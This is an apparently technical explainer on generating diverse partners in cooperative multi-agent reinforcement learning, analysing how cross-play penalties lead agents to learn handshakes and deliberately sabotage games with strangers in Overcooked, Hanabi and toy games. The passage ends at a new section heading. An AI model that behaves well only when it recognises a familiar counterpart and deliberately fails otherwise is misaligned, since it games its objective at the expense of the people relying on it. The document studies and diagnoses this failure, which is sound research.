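# Self-sabotage and its remedies when training partners are generated by incompatibility

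## What does it mean to generate partners by incompatibility?

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to raise a shared score. Many cooperative tasks have more than one good solution, and these solutions are often incompatible. For example, two people who meet in a corridor can pass if both step to their own left or both step to their own right, but they collide if one steps left and the other right. An agent that has practised only with copies of itself settles on one solution and can fail with a partner who has settled on another, however skilled that partner is.

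Researchers study how to prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners under two names, ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination. Zero-shot coordination originally covered only partners from the same training algorithm, but later work widened it to include partners from other algorithms and people (Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani, 2025, *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*).

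The usual remedy is practice with a varied set of partners. Experts can write only a limited number by hand, so researchers look for ways to generate them. One family of methods uses incompatibility, training each new partner to play well with copies of itself and badly with the partners already in the set, in the hope that it will find a new way to play. Sometimes it does, but it can also get low scores with the other partners by sabotaging the game whenever it isn't playing with a copy of itself.

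### Policies, conventions and scores

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent has observed to an action or to action probabilities. J(π₁, π₂) is the expected score when policies π₁ and π₂ fill the two seats of a game, averaged over randomness in the game and in their choices. Self-play is play between copies of the same policy or members of the same trained team, and its expected score is J(π, π). Cross-play is play between agents that were trained separately. A convention is a joint policy that a team uses to solve a coordination problem with several workable solutions. Some writers use the word only for equilibria, in which neither player could do better by changing policy alone.

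Take two robots that approach each other in a corridor and score 1 if they pass and 0 if they collide:

| | Partner steps left | Partner steps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot steps left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Robot steps right** | 0 | 1 |

Self-play training on this game settles on "always left" in about half of all runs and "always right" in the rest, depending on chance events early in the run. When robots from two separate runs are paired, their expected score is one half, because half the time the runs will have settled on different sides. This problem can't be detected from the self-play score, which is perfect whichever side a run settles on.

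In many games the two seats differ, so Loo and colleagues define the cross-play score as the sum over both seatings, J(πA, πB) + J(πB, πA). The formulas here omit the seating. Two policies are compatible if they score at least as well together as they do in self-play.

### Overcooked and Hanabi

Most of the experiments use one of two games. In Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen and try to deliver as many dishes as they can before time runs out. They fetch onions, put them in a pot, fill a dish with the soup and carry it to a counter. Both can see the whole kitchen. Their conventions cover who does which job and how they keep out of each other's way. For example, an agent that has always received its onions from the right may fail to adapt when a human brings them from the left.

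Hanabi is a card game in which players can see each other's cards but not their own. In the two-player version, each player holds five cards from a deck of 50, which has five colours and ranks 1 to 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour in rank order. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight hint tokens to point out all of the partner's cards of one colour or one rank. Discarding a card recovers a token. If a played card does not fit its stack, the team loses one of its three lives, and a team that loses all three scores 0. Otherwise, the score is the number of cards stacked, at most 25.

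Hints are scarce, so good teams give them extra meaning. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) gives the example of a team that uses "blue" as its signal for "play". Another team could use "red" for the same signal.

Mismatched partners can score far worse together than each does in self-play. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) paired several strong agents over 2,000 games each. Rank Bot, which prefers rank hints, averages 24.14 in self-play, and Color Bot, which prefers colour hints, averages 24.32, but together they score less than 5. A third agent, trained by a different method, scores 24.35 in self-play and 22.52 with Color Bot. Compatibility is therefore a matter of degree, and agents trained separately can still develop similar conventions.

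### The same convention in disguise

To get varied partners, several methods reward them for acting differently. They measure the difference as a statistical distance, either between the action probabilities of two policies or between the courses of play that the policies produce. Neither distance takes the score into account.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) illustrates the problem with two Overcooked teams that divide the work in the same way but walk different routes around the kitchen. The teams are far apart by a statistical measure, but swapping one cook between them leaves the score as high as before because neither route gets in the partner's way. The second team therefore adds nothing for an agent that needs practice with unfamiliar partners. Cui and colleagues make the same point with a humanoid robot that could wiggle a finger at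 any moment of an episode. Changing the moment produces a new trajectory without changing how the robot walks.

*Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (Rahman, Fosong and colleagues, 2022) gives a sharper definition. It calls the difference between two partners superficial if the same best response (a policy that scores as high as possible with a given partner) suits both. In its example, an agent and its partner must reach the same landmark. Partners who take different winding paths to landmark A teach the agent only to go to A. Training with one partner who heads for A and another who heads for B teaches the agent to watch where its partner is going.

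Sarkar and colleagues built a small game, Blind Bandits, in which the two kinds of diversity lead to different results. Two players each make a series of left or right moves without seeing the other's. With three moves each there are 64 combinations, of which 16 earn a score S and one earns a score G. All the policies that reach S are compatible with one another, and none is compatible with the policy that reaches G. When the researchers trained two partners with a statistical measure, both almost always ended at S, which they could reach in many different ways. With a penalty on cross-play, the second partner consistently found G. The penalty subtracts the cross-play score, so any further S policy is worth S − S = 0, while the G policy keeps its full value. Blind Bandits is a favourable case for this method, however, because a player who cannot see the partner's moves cannot recognise an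 unfamiliar partner.

### The objective and its derivation

The penalty leads to the following objective for the nth partner, where k runs over the earlier ones:

J(πₙ, πₙ) − α · maxₖ J(πₙ, πₖ)

The weight α sets how strongly the objective rewards a low cross-play score. Only the highest cross-play score counts, because a new partner is redundant if it is compatible with even one earlier partner. Training toward this objective is called cross-play minimization.

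In the corridor, suppose the first partner always steps left and let q be the probability that the second steps right. The second partner's objective is q² + (1 − q)² − α(1 − q), which equals 1 at "always right" and 1 − α at "always left". Any positive α therefore makes "always right" the best choice, but a learner that improves by small steps may still not reach it. For α = 1 the objective reduces to 2q² − q, which falls until q reaches one quarter and then rises, so a learner that starts below one quarter moves toward "always left", the convention it was supposed to avoid. A larger α would help here, but Sarkar and colleagues, who used 0.5 in Overcooked, warn that too large a weight makes training unstable because the two terms then directly oppose each other.

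They derive the objective from the wish to cover partners whom nobody has met yet. Let D be the generated set and draw a stranger π at random from the population the agent will face. The set is as good as its best member for each stranger:

S(D) = E[ max J(π\*, π) ], with the maximum over π\* in D and the average over strangers π.

Now add πₙ to the set. The maximum cannot fall for any stranger, because the old members are all still there. If the stranger happens to play πₙ itself, the best old member scores maxₖ J(πₙ, πₖ) and the new one scores J(πₙ, πₙ). With p(πₙ) for the chance of meeting that stranger, it follows that

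S(Dₙ) ≥ S(Dₙ₋₁) + p(πₙ) · [ J(πₙ, πₙ) − maxₖ J(πₙ, πₖ) ].

The bracket is the training objective with α = 1. The objective omits the factor in front of the bracket, p(πₙ), because during training nobody knows who the strangers will be.

The omission matters. Suppose 60% of the robots in the building keep left and 40% keep right. A set that holds only a left-stepper scores 0.6. Adding a right-stepper contributes 0.4 × (1 − 0), which brings the score to 1. Now add a pair that scores 0.9 together, using an elaborate manoeuvre no other robot performs, and 0 with everyone else. The objective credits this pair with 0.9, almost as much as the right-stepper, although its true contribution is 0.9 × 0 because the probability of meeting such a partner is zero. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that they expect policies that sabotage strangers to have a very low p.

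Even with p restored, the bound is informative only if p is read as the chance of meeting πₙ or a policy that plays much like it. Action probabilities vary continuously, so the chance of meeting exactly πₙ may be zero, which would make the inequality trivially true.

### LIPO

The best-known method of this kind is LIPO ("learning incompatible policies"), from *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies* (Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, 2023). It uses the objective above but trains the whole population at once, so the maximum is over all the other members rather than only the earlier ones.

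Charakorn and colleagues support it with a theorem that incompatible policies are not similar. *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2023) extends the result. Two partners are ε-similar if, for any agent that plays with them, the probability of each possible course of the game with one partner is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε times its probability with the other. An expected score is a sum of probabilities times scores, so if no score is negative, replacing a partner with an ε-similar one lowers the expected score by at most a fraction ε. For example, if an agent's expected score is 20 with one partner, it must be at least 18 with any 0.1-similar partner. If it is lower, the two partners are not 0.1-similar.

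The converse is false, because policies can differ a great deal and remain fully compatible, as the two walking routes in Overcooked show. Proving that incompatible partners are dissimilar also does not prove that they solve the task differently. The ratio for a whole game is the product of the ratios at each step, so small differences accumulate. A ratio of 0.99 at each of 200 steps gives about 0.13 overall, so even two policies this close at every step count as very dissimilar. The theorem also doesn't restrict the kind of difference, which could be deliberate bad play.

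The objective doesn't reward variety among compatible behaviours, so LIPO adds a term that does. Each policy receives a random input z, and training rewards it for behaviour that lets a second network guess z. In a task where two point masses must meet at a landmark, Charakorn and colleagues found that this term spread out the paths, but a population of four covered all the landmarks with or without it. In both this task and one-step matrix games, LIPO found more solutions than the methods they compared it with, including suboptimal solutions that ordinary training tends to miss.

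In a version of Overcooked with several recipes, one LIPO run produced eight partners with recognisable recipe preferences, such as chopped onion, or tomato and lettuce salad. Two preferred tomato and carrot salad, and another two preferred chopped lettuce. Either the penalty had not separated the partners within each pair, or they differed in something other than the recipe. *n-LIPO* (Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, 2025) later extended the method to teams of more than two.

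### Variations on the scheme

Best-response diversity, the method of Rahman and colleagues, trains a best response alongside each partner. It scores every partner with every best response, then raises each partner's score with its own best response and lowers its scores with the others. Each partner is thus trained to be incompatible with the other partners' best responses. This bears more directly on the agent in training, because that agent has to learn those responses.

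*Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2023) shows that, even in simple games, fixed weights can cause such methods to miss conventions that are partly compatible with a known one. Under the objective above, a convention that scores 1 with itself and 0.8 with an earlier partner is worth 0.2 at α = 1 but −0.6 at α = 2, which is less than the 0 given to a policy that never scores with anybody. The paper's alternative, L-BRDiv, replaces the fixed weight with constraints that require each partner's best response to outscore the other best responses with that partner by a small margin. Training adjusts the weights until these constraints hold.

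Sarkar and colleagues also changed the order of training. They train the first partner by plain self-play, freeze it, and add the others one at a time, so the penalty depends only on the policy in training. They found this more stable than training all the partners together, where each partner is trained to differ from others that are still changing.

These schemes train a new partner on two kinds of episode. In self-play its reward is the game's score, and in cross-play its reward is the same score with the sign reversed. In a cooking game, each dish delivered in cross-play therefore lowers the new partner's reward. If no dish is delivered, there is no penalty, whether the two cooks had incompatible plans or one of them stood still.

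## Why does a penalty on cross-play reward sabotage?

A cook that stands still in every episode avoids the penalty but earns nothing in self-play. To earn self-play reward and still avoid the penalty, it has to cook with its own copy and stand still with everyone else, so it must be able to tell them apart. In most games, the first few moves are enough to do this. Sarkar and colleagues call an early action a "handshake" if its purpose is to reveal whether the other player belongs to the same team.

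In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), Lauffer, Shah and colleagues define self-sabotage as an agent acting against its own interest in the underlying game because its training objective rewards something else. In a cooperative game, both players benefit from a high shared score, but cross-play minimization rewards one of them when that score is low.

### Opposite rewards, different observations

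The new cook has the same kitchen and recipe in self-play and cross-play, but its reward has the opposite sign in cross-play. If it had to behave the same way in both, it could score high in self-play and low in cross-play only by finding a way of working that does not fit the old partner's. But a policy chooses actions from observations, and these differ as soon as the two partners act differently, so it can treat them differently. Sarkar and colleagues point out that this can happen by the second timestep, because each player can make an identifying move in the first and see the other's by the second.

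The reward then keeps the same sign until the episode ends. When Cui and colleagues trained Hanabi agents with a plain cross-play penalty, about a quarter of the games were entirely cross-play and the rest were entirely self-play. An agent that could tell by the second turn which kind of game it was in could rely on that for the rest of the game. LIPO has the same weakness, and Loo and colleagues name handshakes and self-sabotage as known risks of its objective.

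Nobody tells the agent which kind of episode it is in, and it needs no concept of a stranger. It only has to learn different actions for different observations. A short calculation shows how informative an observation must be. Suppose a situation arises in a fraction s of self-play episodes and a fraction x of cross-play episodes, and that playing badly from then on costs the team L points. Bad play in that situation lowers the self-play score by sL and the cross-play score by xL, so it changes the training objective by

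αxL − sL = L(αx − s).

The change is positive whenever αx is greater than s. At α = 1, bad play is rewarded in any situation that is more common in cross-play than in self-play. At α = 0.5, the situation has to be more than twice as common in cross-play as in self-play. The gain also grows with L, so the most rewarding response to such a situation is the most damaging one available.

Any habit that makes one team look different from another can lead to sabotage, even if the teams share the same conventions. Suppose a new team happens to leave plates on the left counter while the old partner leaves them on the right. A plate on the right is then more common in cross-play, so training rewards the new team for playing badly whenever one appears there. The new team's members now have a reason never to leave a plate on the right, because a copy of themselves would respond by playing badly. This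 makes the clue more reliable. An accidental habit could therefore become a handshake without any direct reward for signalling. Sarkar and colleagues likewise hypothesise that agents learn to recognise cross-play over repeated updates.

### Why sabotage costs so little

Copies of a strong policy follow a narrow set of paths through the game. In any situation off those paths, s is zero, so what the policy does there doesn't affect its self-play score. Sarkar and colleagues call such a policy under-specified because many policies share its self-play score and differ only in what they would do in those situations. Ordinary self-play training leaves those actions more or less to chance. The penalty on cross-play makes them count, and it gives the most reward to the actions that do the most harm.

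If the handshake takes four steps of a 200-step episode, the team loses about 2% of its working time, but the handshake can lower the cross-play score from close to the self-play score to zero.

*ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this kind of sabotage with a robot chef in a kitchen that has a single-width corridor. The robot cooks well, but if a partner comes too close, it makes a safety stop that lasts for the rest of the episode. A partner who has learned to keep clear never triggers the stop, so the sabotage does not lower that team's score. Once the stop is triggered, the kitchen is blocked and no partner, however skilled, could finish a dish.

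The robot might have learned to stop because its designers put safety first, or because halting in front of strangers raised its training reward. Its behaviour is the same either way, so Wang and colleagues define sabotage as a property of the objective rather than of the policy. By their definition, an objective encourages sabotage if a teammate can score higher on it by becoming incompetent in situations that it reaches with the agent in training. Incompetence means that even the best possible partner would do badly from there.

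Requiring a higher self-play score does not remove the incentive to sabotage. Wang and colleagues examine this requirement for a closely related objective, which rewards a teammate for the gap between the score it gets with its best response and the score it gets with the agent in training. They prove that giving the first score enough extra weight guarantees a teammate that does well with its best response from the start of the game. The robot chef meets that standard. Its stop widens the gap without changing its score with its best response, so the objective still rewards stopping.

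### The plate in a strange place

Sarkar and colleagues use their two compatible Overcooked teams, which differ only in the routes they walk, to explain the handshake. If the second team adds a handshake, its blue cook starts the game by putting a plate down in an odd place. A green cook from the same team picks up the plate, and the two make soup. A green cook from the first team has no reason to touch the plate and keeps fetching onions. When the blue cook sees that the plate has not moved, it stops helping. Sarkar and colleagues label these outcomes "handshake acknowledged" and "handshake rejected" in their conference slides.

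The cross-play score collapses, although both teams still make soup the same way after the handshake. The first team's cook could not have avoided this by being better at Overcooked, because it finished training before the handshake existed and picking up a misplaced plate has no value in the game itself.

An agent can refuse to cooperate in any way the game allows. Sarkar and colleagues mention doing nothing for the rest of the episode. In recordings of trained Overcooked agents, Lauffer and colleagues saw agents standing in front of the plate dispenser so that their partner could not finish any dish. In Hanabi, Cui and colleagues' agents played cards they could tell were unplayable, which costs the team lives. These agents also did this with partners they had never met in training, which suggests that they were reacting to the absence of a copy of themselves rather than to a particular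 opponent.

### Games in which the partner stays invisible

A handshake is useless if a player cannot see the other's answer, as in Blind Bandits, the game of left and right moves. The team scores S if player 1 opens with left and player 2 finishes with left. It scores G if player 1 opens with right and then plays only left, while player 2 plays only left until finishing with right. Every other combination scores 0.

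A policy in this game gets the same observations whoever its partner is, so it cannot treat a copy differently from a stranger. Suppose a new partner tries to score S with its own copy and 0 with an earlier S team. It must open with left as player 1 and finish with left as player 2, or it would fail with its copy. But those are the only moves that the earlier team needs from it, so the mixed pair also scores S. The new partner can do well in self-play and badly in cross-play only by learning G, which is the result the penalty was meant to produce. Sarkar and colleagues therefore trained on Blind Bandits with the plain penalty and no protection against handshakes.

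A handshake requires only some information about the partner. A version of Overcooked that made the other cook invisible would still allow the plate handshake, because the blue cook just has to see whether the plate has moved.

### A two-round example

The following game, made up for this explanation, has two players and two rounds. In round 1 each player shows a signal, a or b, which does not itself affect the score, and both players see both signals. In round 2 each player plays A, plays B or quits. The team scores 1 if both play A, 0.8 if both play B and 0 if one plays A and the other B. If either player quits, the team scores −1.

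The population already contains one partner, which shows a and always plays A. Consider four candidates for the second place, with α = 1:

| Candidate | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Copy:** shows a, always plays A | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| **B-player:** shows either signal, always plays B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 |
| **Switcher:** shows b, plays A if the signals match and B if they differ | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
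| **Saboteur:** shows b, plays A if the signals match and quits if they differ | 1 | −1 | 1 − (−1) = 2 |

The B-player is the only candidate with a different convention. Two B-players coordinate on B, but a B-player fails with the existing partner because that partner plays A. The switcher and the saboteur play A with their own copies, just as the existing partner does. Both show the signal b and play A only if their partner also shows b. The existing partner shows a, so with it they choose an action that spoils the score.

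No policy can beat the saboteur's score of 2, because a self-play score cannot exceed 1 and a cross-play score cannot fall below −1. The saboteur also comes first for every positive weight α, since it scores 1 + α, while the switcher scores 1, the B-player 0.8 and the copy 1 − α.

Even without the option to quit, the switcher would score highest, with 1 to the B-player's 0.8. It needs no destructive action. It plays B, a good move with a partner who also plays B, but only when it can tell that the other player is not a copy of itself.

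Deducting points for signalling would remove the incentive to sabotage only if the deduction were very large. If each b shown takes f points off the team's score, two saboteurs score 1 − 2f together, and a saboteur with the existing partner scores −1 − f. The objective is then (1 − 2f) − (−1 − f) = 2 − f. For any f below 1.2, this is higher than the 0.8 for a B-player that shows a. When f is between 0.5 and 1.2, saboteurs therefore do better on the objective even though two of them together have a negative score.

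The problem grows with the number of signals. If players can also show c, a third partner can show c, play A with its own copy and quit with everyone else. It scores 1 in self-play and −1 with each of the other two, so its objective is again 2. Each further signal allows one more partner of this kind, so the population can grow to the number of signals with the best possible training results, even though every member plays A with its own copy.

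Without round 1, the problem disappears at α = 1. Let p, q and r be the probabilities that a candidate plays A, plays B or quits. Its self-play score is p² + 0.8q² − (2r − r²), where 2r − r² is the chance that at least one of two copies quits. Its cross-play score is p − r. Subtracting the second from the first gives

p² + 0.8q² + r² − p − r.

A probability is never smaller than its square, so p² − p and r² − r are at most zero and the whole expression is at most 0.8. Only the B-player reaches that value. A candidate that always quits scores −1 − (−1) = 0, because it cannot recognise its copy and so quits on it too. With a penalty weight above 1.8, however, always quitting would outscore the B-player.

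Wang and colleagues found that training produced this kind of policy in a similar game. Their game lasts up to five steps, and both players see the full history of moves. Two of the three actions lead to cooperative outcomes, while the third subtracts a point and ends the game immediately. When they trained teammates on the gap between the two scores, without protection against sabotage, the teammates chose the third action with near certainty in over a third of the situations in which the game was still running.

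### What the generalist agent learns from a refusal

Suppose the generalist agent, which the population is meant to train, practises the two-round game with the existing partner and the B-player. When the B-player shows b, the agent scores 0 if it plays A and 0.8 if it plays B, so it can learn to play A after a and B after b. When it later meets a stranger who shows b and plays B, it scores 0.8.

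If the saboteur replaces the B-player, it quits when the agent shows a, and the team scores −1 whether the agent plays A, plays B or quits as well. Reinforcement learning works by comparing the results of different actions, and here the results are all the same. Wang and colleagues argue that incompetent teammates in general cause this problem, because the score is low whatever the agent does, so the agent learns little about the behaviour that competent partners would reward.

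The switcher is less harmful in this respect. An agent that shows a to a switcher and then plays B scores 0.8, so it gets some practice with B. The saboteur scores higher than the switcher on the training objective, even though it is a worse training partner.

An agent paired with the saboteur can improve in one way, by showing b itself. The signals then match, the saboteur plays A, and the team scores 1. In a game with two signals, the agent would soon discover this by trial and error. In Overcooked, the equivalent would be to pick up one particular misplaced plate at the right moment, which an agent early in training would rarely do by accident. If it did learn the trick, the trick would work only with that one artificial partner. Cui and colleagues call adapting to such partners a "non-goal", because these partners play badly on purpose instead of offering a meaningfully different way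 to play.

The password doesn't help with anyone else. An agent that has practised with the existing partner and the saboteur can score 1 with both by showing b and playing A. But it scores 0 when it meets the stranger who plays B, just as it would have if it had practised with the existing partner alone.

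## How can sabotage be told apart from genuine incompatibility?

A low cross-play score has three possible causes. The two partners may follow different workable conventions. One may be brittle, meaning it plays well only in situations its own team produces. Or one may be sabotaging the game. Cui and colleagues listed these explanations but had no "problem agnostic means" of identifying brittle or sabotaging partners, so they relied on measurements specific to Hanabi.

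The Button Game, a toy problem in *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025), isolates brittleness from the need for a convention. The first player sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. A numbered bulb lights up, and its number is always odd for one animal and even for the other. The second player sees the bulb and guesses the animal. The players don't need a convention, because the bulb identifies the animal whichever button the first player presses. Yet when Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs by self-play, the guessers failed with other pairs' button-pressers, because they had learned only the bulbs that their own partners lit. A guesser trained with a random button-presser got perfect scores with everyone.

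A brittle policy's mistakes in unfamiliar situations are more or less accidental, whereas cross-play minimization trains a saboteur to do damage in those situations. A saboteur's mistakes should therefore be worse and more consistent than a brittle policy's.

### A measured case in Hanabi

Cui and colleagues provide the clearest measurements. They trained Hanabi agents with a plain cross-play penalty, a baseline they call "self-play worst response". Each agent learned to differ from a fixed policy, the repulser, which was its partner in a quarter of the training games (λ = 0.25).

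The expected reward is 0.75 · J(π, π) − 0.25 · J(π, μ), where μ is the repulser. Dividing by 0.75 gives the cross-play minimization objective with weight α = 1/3. At that weight, playing badly increases the expected reward in any situation that is more than three times as common in cross-play as in self-play.

There were four repulsers. Rank Bot and Color Bot prefer rank hints and colour hints, Clone Bot imitates human players, and OBL comes from off-belief learning, a method that discourages agents from inventing arbitrary signals. Cui and colleagues trained three agents against each repulser, starting from different random seeds:

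| Repulser | Self-play score | Score with repulser | Score between separate runs | Known unplayable cards per game with repulser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rank Bot** | 23.86 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 2.36 |
| **Color Bot** | 23.90 | 0.01 | 1.36 | 1.14 |
| **Clone Bot** | 23.90 | 0.00 | 6.22 | 2.17 |
| **OBL** | 23.82 | 0.00 | 3.39 | 2.04 |

The self-play scores and the scores with the repulser would fit an excellent new convention just as well as sabotage. Comparing the agents' habits doesn't rule out sabotage either. Cui and colleagues tabulated how often each action follows each other action, and found that the worst-response agents differed from their repulsers. But an agent can have a new convention for games with its copy and still deliberately lose with every other partner, so proving sabotage wouldn't prove that its self-play is unoriginal.

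### Moves that the agent knows to be bad

The last column of the table is the most direct evidence. It counts the cards an agent played even though the information it had received showed they could not fit any stack. The average was 1.57 per game with the three repulsers an agent had not trained against. An ordinary OBL agent playing with a copy of itself does this 0.057 times per game, or about once in 18 games.

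The worst-response agents also caused the loss of 2.67 of the team's three lives per game. If two partners merely misunderstand each other, they should share the mistakes more evenly. Agents from ADVERSITY, Cui and colleagues' own method, caused the loss of 1.42 lives.

OBL in self-play is a weak control for brittleness because it never encounters unfamiliar situations. ADVERSITY agents paired with their repulsers are a better control, since these teams are also mismatched but play at most 0.10 known unplayable cards per game. Ordinary self-play agents from separate training runs would be the most useful control, but Cui and colleagues do not report a count for them.

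The count is also too low for some saboteurs. Once all five stacks have a 1, a player who learns that a card is a 1 knows it is useless, but a player who learns only that it is red can't rule out that it is playable. An agent paired with Color Bot therefore holds fewer cards that it knows to be bad. Cui and colleagues found that it plays cards blindly instead, which is poor play but does not meet their strict definition. The average count over the four repulsers is 1.93. If the 2.67 lost lives come from the same kind of games, the strict definition misses more than a quarter of them.

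A test like this requires somebody to specify which moves are bad, which is fairly easy in Hanabi. It is harder in Overcooked, where a cook who stands still may be refusing to work, waiting for the soup or making way for the other cook. Lauffer and colleagues recognised the blocking of the plate dispenser only by watching recordings.

### Failure with every stranger

Agents with different conventions are usually compatible to some degree. In Cui and colleagues' tests, for example, every pairing of the four repulsers scored more than 4 points. A saboteur that reacts whenever its partner is not a copy of itself should instead fail with every other partner, however close their conventions are to its own.

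The worst-response agents come close to this pattern. Each of the twelve can play with three repulsers that it did not train against. The average score is below half a point in 27 of these 36 pairings, and the highest across all of them is 3.30. But a smaller comparison in the same paper, with one worst-response agent per repulser, has two clear exceptions. The agents trained against Color Bot and Clone Bot each score about 10 with Rank Bot. Some pairs of worst-response agents also do fairly well together, scoring up to 11.96. A saboteur may mistake another agent for its copy, at least for part of the game.

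Agents with no reason to sabotage can also fail uniformly, which weakens uniform failure as evidence of sabotage. *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (Canaan, Togelius and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier agents that were simply trained independently, yet scored 20 to 22 in self-play and only 0 to 5 with each other.

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) gives a starker case. In four-player Hanabi, ordinary self-play agents scored 24.59 with the partners they had trained with and 0.31 with partners from other training runs. The researchers then raised the entropy coefficient, which rewards an agent for keeping its choices random during training, and had the trained agents always take their most probable action. Scores across runs rose to 24.10. Nothing in the training rewarded failure, so the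 near-zero scores had come from arbitrary conventions or brittleness rather than sabotage.

Hanabi's scoring rule makes sabotage harder to distinguish from incompatibility. A team that stacks 15 cards and then loses its third life scores 0, the same as a team that deliberately lost from the start. Two-player Hanabi is more forgiving than the four-player game, and Forkel and colleagues' ordinary two-player agents still averaged 15.45 across runs. The near-zero scores of Cui and colleagues' two-player agents are therefore more suspicious than they would be with four players.

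### Disagreement between runs

If a repulser leaves one natural alternative convention, separate training runs should tend to find it, and the resulting agents should be able to play together. Handshakes are arbitrary, so separate runs are likely to pick different ones. The worst-response agents fit the handshake explanation, since even those trained against the same repulser averaged only 0.64 to 6.22 with each other.

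These averages come from very few pairs. Three seeds give three pairings, and for OBL the scores were 0, 0 and 10.16. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) examine this kind of measurement in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, using Yokai, a cooperative game that other researchers proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. They found that cross-play scores fall into clusters, so a small sample of seeds can miss a cluster or give it too much weight. In one of their set-ups, three of the eight seeds were much weaker than the rest. They also point out that pairing every seed with every other counts each weak seed many times.

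Their main, more reassuring result comes from agents trained in 11 versions of the code with Other-Play, a method that keeps agents from choosing arbitrarily between equivalent options. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. At least for Other-Play, a researcher can therefore measure agreement by changing only the seed.

Agents can also disagree without sabotage. Forkel and colleagues' ordinary two-player agents scored nine points lower when paired with partners from other runs. ADVERSITY's agents also disagreed between runs for two of the four repulsers, although they hardly ever played cards they knew were bad.

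Agreement between agents doesn't rule out sabotage either. In the two-round game with signals a and b, the best saboteur shows b in every run, so saboteurs from separate runs would score a perfect 1 with each other.

### An action that only a saboteur would use

Researchers can also change the game so that sabotage is easy to see. Lauffer and colleagues did this in STORM, a grid game in which two agents pick up green and red coins and score when they meet with matching colours. They added a penalty of 0.1 for every timestep that either agent spends in the top-left square. The square has no other use, so staying there only lowers the shared score.

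Lauffer and colleagues then trained agents with CoMeDi, a method that Sarkar and colleagues designed to prevent sabotage. In cross-play, these agents soon learned to run up a large penalty, while agents trained with Lauffer and colleagues' own method avoided the penalty square with every partner. Three other tasks include an action that serves the same purpose as entering the square: quitting in Wang and colleagues' five-step game, leaving the arena in a task by Loo and colleagues, and stepping off the line in Sarkar and colleagues' Balance Beam. Loo and colleagues chose a simple task because they found self-sabotage "challenging to define" in more complex ones.

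Adding a sabotage action to a game tests the training method rather than a finished agent, because an agent has to train in the altered game to learn to use the action. The action also makes sabotage easier than in the original game, so the test may exaggerate how often sabotage would occur there. Agents that don't use the action may still be sabotaging the score in another way. In the original STORM, for example, CoMeDi's agents drove the cross-play score to zero without a penalty square.

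### Tests that need less knowledge of the game

One easy check is to train ordinary self-play agents in the same game and see how well agents from different runs play together. In Cramped Room, the simplest Overcooked kitchen, two populations that Lauffer and colleagues trained with cross-play penalties scored 220 and 240 in self-play but only 2 and 1.25 in cross-play. Gessler and colleagues' ordinary agents scored 259 in self-play and 257 with each other, so the kitchen does not usually lead separate runs to incompatible conventions. The near-zero scores therefore need another explanation, which the recordings provided.

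The check can't rule out rare conventions, however. Lauffer and colleagues also found a partner for Cramped Room that moved counterclockwise and scored 4.6 with an agent that relied on clockwise traffic. The partner moved in a way that ordinary training had not produced, but it wasn't refusing to cook.

Retraining can also help tell the two apart. Gessler and colleagues recorded games between mismatched Overcooked agents, saved every tenth state and started further self-play from those states. The mismatched agents never trained together, so they could not agree on a convention. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, the gap between self-play and cross-play scores shrank from 61 points to 8, and in Counter Circuit from 104 to 44. Most of the gap in these kitchens was therefore due to brittleness. The same training often had little effect in new kitchens where one cook has to tell the other which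 recipe to make, and in one case the gap went from 175 to 183.

If the gap remains after this treatment, it points to a real difference in conventions. If it closes and the agents were trained with a cross-play penalty, the gap could have come from either brittleness or sabotage, because self-play from those states also gives a saboteur a reason to cooperate there. Gessler and colleagues could attribute their result to brittleness because their agents' training never gave them a reason to sabotage.

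Wang and colleagues propose a test that leaves the suspect agent unchanged. They pair it with its best response and replace a growing share ε of the best response's actions with random ones. They expect the score to drop sharply at some noise level if the agent relies on a handshake, whereas an honest agent's score should decline smoothly. With teammates generated by their own method, the average score in Counter Circuit was 140.6 without noise, 140.4 at ε = 0.1, 102.3 at ε = 0.5 and 16.3 when every action was random.

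How much the score falls at low noise may be more informative than the shape of the curve. Suppose the handshake is one particular move out of six at a set moment, and missing it reduces the score to zero. At ε = 0.1 the best response misses it with probability 0.1 × 5/6, so the average score falls by about 8%. The score falls linearly as ε grows, so the curve shows no sudden drop. If instead any wrong move in the first 20 steps triggers a refusal, about 82% of games fail at ε = 0.1. The observed loss at that level was only 0.1%, which is strong evidence against widespread handshakes in this population. But this loss is an average over many teammates, and a single saboteur among 30 would lower the average score by only about 0.3% in the one-move case.

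A brittle agent would also lose performance at low noise, so this test detects dependence on exact moves but not its cause. Wang and colleagues applied it only to teammates from their own method, so there is no curve from a known saboteur to compare against.

Their definition of incompetence suggests a more demanding test, which is to start from a state where a mismatched pair is stuck and train a new partner to do as well as possible with the suspect from there. If the new partner succeeds, the suspect would still cooperate and the original pair had a coordination problem. If it fails, the cause may be sabotage, brittleness or insufficient training of the new partner. Insufficient training is a serious possibility. Wang and colleagues trained another best response for each of five Counter Circuit teammates, with twice the training budget, and the new scores ranged from 29 points below the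 originals to 23 above.

This test would identify the saboteur in the two-round game, because no partner can recover the score once the saboteur quits. It would not flag the switcher, because a new partner could still score by playing B.

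## How does mixed play take away the reason to sabotage?

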